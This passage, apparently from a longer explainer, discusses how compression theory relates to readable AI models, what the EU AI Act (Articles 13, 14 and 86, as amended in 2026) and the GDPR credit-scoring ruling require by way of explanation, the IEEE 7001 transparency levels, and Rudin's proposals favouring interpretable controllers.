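Weight-sparse training and sparse autoencoders both describe a network with fewer active parts and hope that people will find the result easier to read. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, try to explain when this hope is justified. They treat an explanation as a message that should be as short as possible while still letting its reader reconstruct the model:

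length of the full description = length of the explanation + length of the corrections it needs

The first term measures an explanation's complexity and the second measures its errors. Gauderis and colleagues set a limit on the errors and then look for the shortest explanation within it. The limit applies to every part of the model as well as to the final output, so the false account in which the mountain-car controller has a memory would fail.

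One proposal is to shorten explanations by restructuring the model without changing what it does. For example, the mountain-car rule could be stored as a table with an entry for each combination of position, in steps of 0.01, and velocity, in steps of 0.001. The rule "push in the direction of motion" could replace all of the table's roughly 25,000 entries.

A shorter description isn't always easier to read, as anyone who has opened a compressed computer file knows. Gauderis and colleagues therefore split the length of an explanation into the cost of describing the model's parts and connections, *L*(rep), and the cost of relating those parts to human ideas, *L*(int). Restructuring a model *M* into *M*′ gives a more concise explanation only if it saves at least as much on the first as it adds to the second:

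*L*(rep, *M*) − *L*(rep, *M*′) ≥ *L*(int, *M*′) − *L*(int, *M*)

A computer can calculate the left side, but the right side depends on the reader. Gauderis and colleagues prove that compression always helps if the measure of length ranks models by how hard they are for people to understand. But nobody has such a measure, so the proof assumes most of what one would want to know.

The hope of finding one rests on a conjecture by Ayonrinde and Jaburi, the weak principle of explanatory optimism. It holds, roughly, that if a system performs well because it has captured real regularities in the world, people can understand most of its important behaviour, at least up to some level of complexity. The proofs do not depend on the conjecture, but if it is false for some model, compressing that model will not produce readable parts.

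The small circuits that Gao and colleagues found are some evidence for the conjecture. Evidence from readers is less encouraging, since naming repeated conditions shortened the rules that Lage and colleagues tested but slowed people down. Gauderis and colleagues offer a theory and leave practical tools to future work, so they have no reader experiments to compare with this result. Gao and colleagues also acknowledge that more capable language models may perform complex tasks in ways that cannot be described simply, in which case even the shortest accurate explanation would be too long for a supervisor to read.

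## Laws and standards: what overseers are entitled to see

Some laws give overseers and affected people a right to information about a system, so designers cannot always decide how much of it to explain. The EU's rules require that people can interpret an output or understand a decision, but designers can use either an inherently interpretable model or an unreadable one with a post-hoc explanation.

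### Three articles of the AI Act

Under the EU's AI Act, the provider is the organisation that develops a system and the deployer is the one that uses it. The duties below apply only to high-risk systems, which fall into two groups. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, such as credit scoring, recruitment and keeping road traffic or electricity supplies safe. AI that works as a safety component of a product covered by the laws listed in Annex I can also be high-risk.

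The European Commission's *Article 13*, the current text of the Act's transparency rule, requires that deployers be able to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The provider must supply instructions stating the system's purpose, tested accuracy and known risks. "Where applicable", the instructions must also describe any capability the system has to help explain its output. A provider whose system has no such capability can apparently omit that item, but must still meet the general duty.

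The instructions must state the system's accuracy, but the list of required contents doesn't include how closely an explanation matches the system. A provider could report that its system is 99% accurate in tests and attach an explanation that matches the system only 80% of the time, without mentioning the 80%. A regulator might still object, since the instructions have to be complete and correct.

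The European Commission's *Article 14* covers the people who oversee the system. As far as is "appropriate and proportionate", they must be able to:

- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware that people tend to rely on such systems too much
- interpret its output correctly, for example with the interpretation tools available
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
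- stop it safely, with a stop button or something similar

A stop button works as well on a neural network as on a decision tree. Of the duties in Article 14, the duty to interpret output correctly comes closest to requiring a faithful explanation, but it suits a credit score better than a controller. A command to steer three degrees left needs little interpretation, and a supervisor is more likely to want to know what the car will do next. The duty to detect anomalies may therefore matter more for autonomous systems. The grid-world agent that followed the wall behaved perfectly in training, and its designers recognised the problem by reading its decision tree, but Article 14 does not require providers to make that kind of reading possible.

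Affected people are entitled to less information. The European Commission's *Article 86* applies when a deployer bases a decision on a high-risk system from Annex III, and the decision has legal or similarly serious effects that the person considers harmful. The deployer must then explain the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken". A bank could probably comply by telling an applicant that a model gave the application a low score, mainly because of missed payments, and that an employee refused it because of that score. The bank would not have to describe the rest of the model's computation.

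Article 86 also excludes one group of Annex III systems, which the law firm Steptoe identifies as safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. This group includes many of the Annex III systems most likely to be autonomous controllers. A driver injured at a junction could not use Article 86 to find out why an AI system had changed the traffic lights.

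### When the duties start, and which controllers escape them

The duties in Articles 13 and 14 do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, delays them until 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in products under Annex I. Lawmakers did this because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

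The Act's general starting date, 2 August 2026, seems to apply to Article 86, because the article is in a different chapter from the postponed rules. But the rules for classifying a system as high-risk have been postponed, so it is doubtful whether anyone can use the right in Article 86 before December 2027.

A provider that lawfully puts one unit of a system on the market before the cut-off date can keep selling the same model without meeting the new duties, as long as the design does not change significantly. This exemption could discourage manufacturers from simplifying old controllers to make them readable, because replacing a network with a distilled tree would probably count as a significant change and might subject them to the new duties.

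The amendment also clarifies that a component is a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI that only improves performance has no safety function. The Belgian wind-farm controller is meant to save money, so it would probably fall outside the definition unless a malfunction could endanger people or equipment. Its designers insisted that experts be able to justify every effect in it, which is probably more than the Act would have required.

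### Machines and aircraft

Most robots are machinery, and the 2026 amendment moved machinery into a group of products to which Articles 13 and 14 do not apply directly. Instead, the European Commission must add requirements reflecting those articles to the EU's Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Until it does, a company that builds warehouse robots can't know exactly what its customers' supervisors will be entitled to see.

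Civil aviation also has its own law, Regulation (EU) 2018/1139. When adopting detailed rules under it, the Commission must take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account without interfering with the sector's existing authorities and certification procedures. The amendment extends this instruction to parts of the aviation law that the original Act did not cover. "Taking into account" gives the Commission more discretion than the wording for machinery does, so the aviation law does not settle whether an autonomous drone needs a readable controller or whether test results and a post-hoc explanation will be enough.

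### A refused phone contract

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), a data protection case, European judges considered what an explanation must contain. An Austrian phone company refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her credit insufficient. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people in her position to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and an Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not provided it. According to CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, the administrative court in Vienna thought she should receive, among other things, the formula behind her score.

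The EU's highest court took a different view in February 2025. The company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied", according to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The customer must be able to understand which of her data the company used, and how, so that she can challenge the decision. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) reports that neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is concise and intelligible enough.

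Suppose a credit score is a weighted sum of 40 quantities. A customer who received all 40 weights might still not realise that an out-of-date address had lowered her score, or know whether correcting it would have got her the contract. The Court suggested telling people how far a change in their data would have changed the result. A company could tell a customer, for example, that she would have passed if she had lived at her present address for two years.

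A company can give a true counterfactual explanation like this one for an unreadable model by changing the address in the records and rerunning the model. It doesn't have to find the smallest change that would reverse the decision. The ruling therefore allows companies to keep unreadable models.

The Court was stricter about faithfulness. Rudin complained in 2018 that it was unclear whether the GDPR required an explanation to be accurate, complete or faithful to the model. The words "actually applied" partly resolve this. An explanation that left out race although the model used it, like some that Lakkaraju and Bastani showed to law students, would not tell people which of their data had affected the decision. However, the Court did not set a minimum fidelity or prescribe a way to check it.

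A readable model does not automatically satisfy the ruling either. A decision tree with a thousand tests is still an algorithm, so its owner would have to explain the relevant path in plain words. The CORELS rule list for predicting arrests might be short enough to hand over as it is.

Companies can't withhold information simply by calling their model a trade secret. They must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or the court, which decides how much the customer may see. An authority could therefore examine a whole model while the customer received only a summary. Such an examination would help more with a secret formula like COMPAS than with a neural network, which the authority could not interpret either.

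The GDPR right covers decisions about people that a system makes from their personal data without human involvement. It would apply to a software agent that turned down customers but not to a robot choosing its route. Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions that people make based on a system's output, but it applies only where no other EU law provides the same right. This may limit its practical effect, according to an article from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme.

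### Different levels for different audiences

IEEE 7001-2021 is a voluntary engineering standard for the transparency of autonomous systems. Alan Winfield and colleagues described a draft of it in *IEEE P7001: A Proposed Standard on Transparency* (2021). It separates five audiences: users, the public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. Engineers can specify or assess a system's transparency to each audience on a scale from 0 to 5, so a robot may score highly for investigators and poorly for bystanders.

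For users, level 1 in the draft requires information about how the system behaves. At level 3, users can ask why the system just did something, and at level 4, what it would do in a given situation. A system with an unreadable network could answer the level 4 question by running the network in a simulation of that situation, and the answer would be as accurate as the simulation. The level 3 question would be harder, because a plausible reason may not be the one that caused the action.

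*An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) proposes a robot that answers both kinds of question using a controller that is readable from the start. In the paper's example, a rover patrols a store of radioactive waste, and an inspector asks why it can't go to a particular point. The rover's software tries out the instruction without moving the rover, finds the rule that blocks it, and replies that the point is too close to a storage drum.

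The rover's main decisions come from explicit beliefs, goals and plans, as in the agents that Winikoff studied, while neural networks do only narrower jobs such as recognising objects. A checking program can prove properties of the same code that makes these decisions. Luckcuck and colleagues had not built the system, and their proposal has no legal force. But some of them had earlier worked with staff of Britain's nuclear regulator to write principles recommending that autonomous components be "as transparent and verifiable as possible". This recommendation comes closer to favouring readable controllers than anything in Articles 13 and 14.

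### Two rules that would favour readable models

Rudin thinks a right to an explanation is too weak, because a poor explanation can satisfy it. She proposes banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. Her weaker alternative would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. She expects this to have a similar effect, because developers would have to try those methods and could be criticised for doing so carelessly.

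A company can't easily charge for every use of a rule list that anyone can copy, so Rudin suggests paying developers a lump sum and publishing the model. She also admits that an overly broad ban could discourage companies from useful work.

Her proposals are easiest to apply when the two models perform equally well. In Ringer and Tokic's mountain-car experiment, the network needed about 101 steps to reach the hilltop and the distilled tree about 102. Under a literal reading, the ban would not apply, and the developer could sell the network because it was about one step faster. If a regulator allowed a margin of, say, 2%, the developer would have to use the tree. But a margin that is harmless for travel time might be unacceptable for a lorry's collision rate, so each task would need its own margin.

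The regulator would also need a way to measure such a small difference. Suppose the number of steps per episode has a standard deviation of 10. After 100 episodes with each controller, the standard error of the difference is about 1.4 steps, which is more than the difference. Reducing the standard error to half a step takes about 800 episodes with each controller. If the law treated controllers as equal until someone proved otherwise, a developer could escape the ban just by running a longer test.

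The result also depends on what the regulator measures. A rule based on lap times would allow the network in Verma and colleagues' racing experiments, but one based on finishing unfamiliar tracks would ban it, because only the distilled programs finished those tracks.

The reporting rule needs no legal definition of equal performance. A buyer would see both figures and decide whether a readable controller was worth one extra step, as readers of the wind-farm study could do in euros. The EU could introduce the rule by adding one item to Article 13, which already requires providers to report the accuracy of the system they sell.

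However, a developer who wants to sell a network has little reason to look hard for a good tree. A buyer who saw only Marton and colleagues' results would conclude that trees can't control the lunar lander, although Ringer and Tokic's distilled tree controlled it well. But that tree could have up to 1,024 leaves, and few people would call that readable. A useful report would have to state how the developer searched, for how long, and how large the resulting model was. Outsiders would also need access to the simulator to look for a better model themselves.

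Both proposals compare the models without their supervisors. Suppose a network makes 10 dangerous mistakes a year and its supervisor catches 2, while a tree makes 12 and its supervisor catches 5. The tree performs worse alone but leaves 7 mistakes uncaught instead of 8. A regulator who compared only the models would prefer the network. But the experiments on reliance don't establish that supervisors would catch more of the tree's mistakes, so the regulator would have to test people with both models before assuming the tree has that advantage.
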